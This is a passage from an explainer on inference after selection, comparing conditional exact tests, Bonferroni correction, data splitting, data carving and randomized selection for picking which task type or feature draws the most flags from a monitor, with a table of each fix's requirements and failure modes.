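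For small counts, Fithian and colleagues describe a conditional version of Fisher's exact test. In their example, a trial selects the treatments with the fewest heart attacks. The test compares a selected treatment's count only with counts that would also have led to its selection.

For the same reason, near ties are a problem when flags are rare. Suppose a monitor handles many types of task, and each type would average two flags if all were equally risky. The type with the most flags has eight, and the runner-up has seven. The probability that a given type gets eight or more flags by chance is 0.0011, and the probability that it gets seven or more is 0.0045. If the researcher would also have selected a type that tied for first place, the conditional p-value is about 0.0011 / 0.0045, or 0.24. Small counts often differ by only one or two, so the conditional test will seldom have much power.

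An exact conditional test can also lose all its power if the regression adjusts for a continuous variable, such as the strength of another feature. Fithian and colleagues explain that the test must hold a certain weighted sum of the outcomes fixed. With a continuous variable, almost every possible set of outcomes gives a different sum, so fixing the sum fixes every outcome and leaves nothing to test. In practice, researchers then have to use a normal approximation.

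A Bonferroni correction with exact p-values avoids both the unstable splits and the sensitivity to the runner-up, so it is usually the best choice for rare outcomes if the list was complete before anyone saw the flags. It would still miss the feature that doubles the flag rate, since 2.7 standard errors is below the 3.7 needed for 200 features. An even chance of detecting it would require about twice as many flags.

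### What each fix requires

The widths in the table are for one winner among 200 features, measured in standard errors computed from all the data. A naive 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side.

| Fix | What the researcher must know about the search | Guarantee | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous intervals (Bonferroni) | Every candidate, listed without using the verdicts | All intervals contain the truth at once in 95% of repetitions | ±3.7 standard errors | The list omits wordings that the researcher tried, or the wrong feature wins |
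| Conditional inference on all the data | The exact selection rule and the scores that decided the winner | Conditional coverage | Small after a clear win, very large after a near tie | The runner-up is close, or somebody chose informally |
| Data splitting | Only that the search never used the test data | Conditional coverage | ±2.8 standard errors and a weaker search | Another split selects another feature, or related pairs fall in both parts |
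| Data carving | How likely the selection data were to produce the same choice | Conditional coverage | More power than splitting, but harder to compute | Nobody can calculate the probability of selection |
| Random choice by a known formula | The formula, which the software must use when selecting | Conditional coverage | A slightly lower-scoring winner on average | The researcher has already picked the winner in the usual way |
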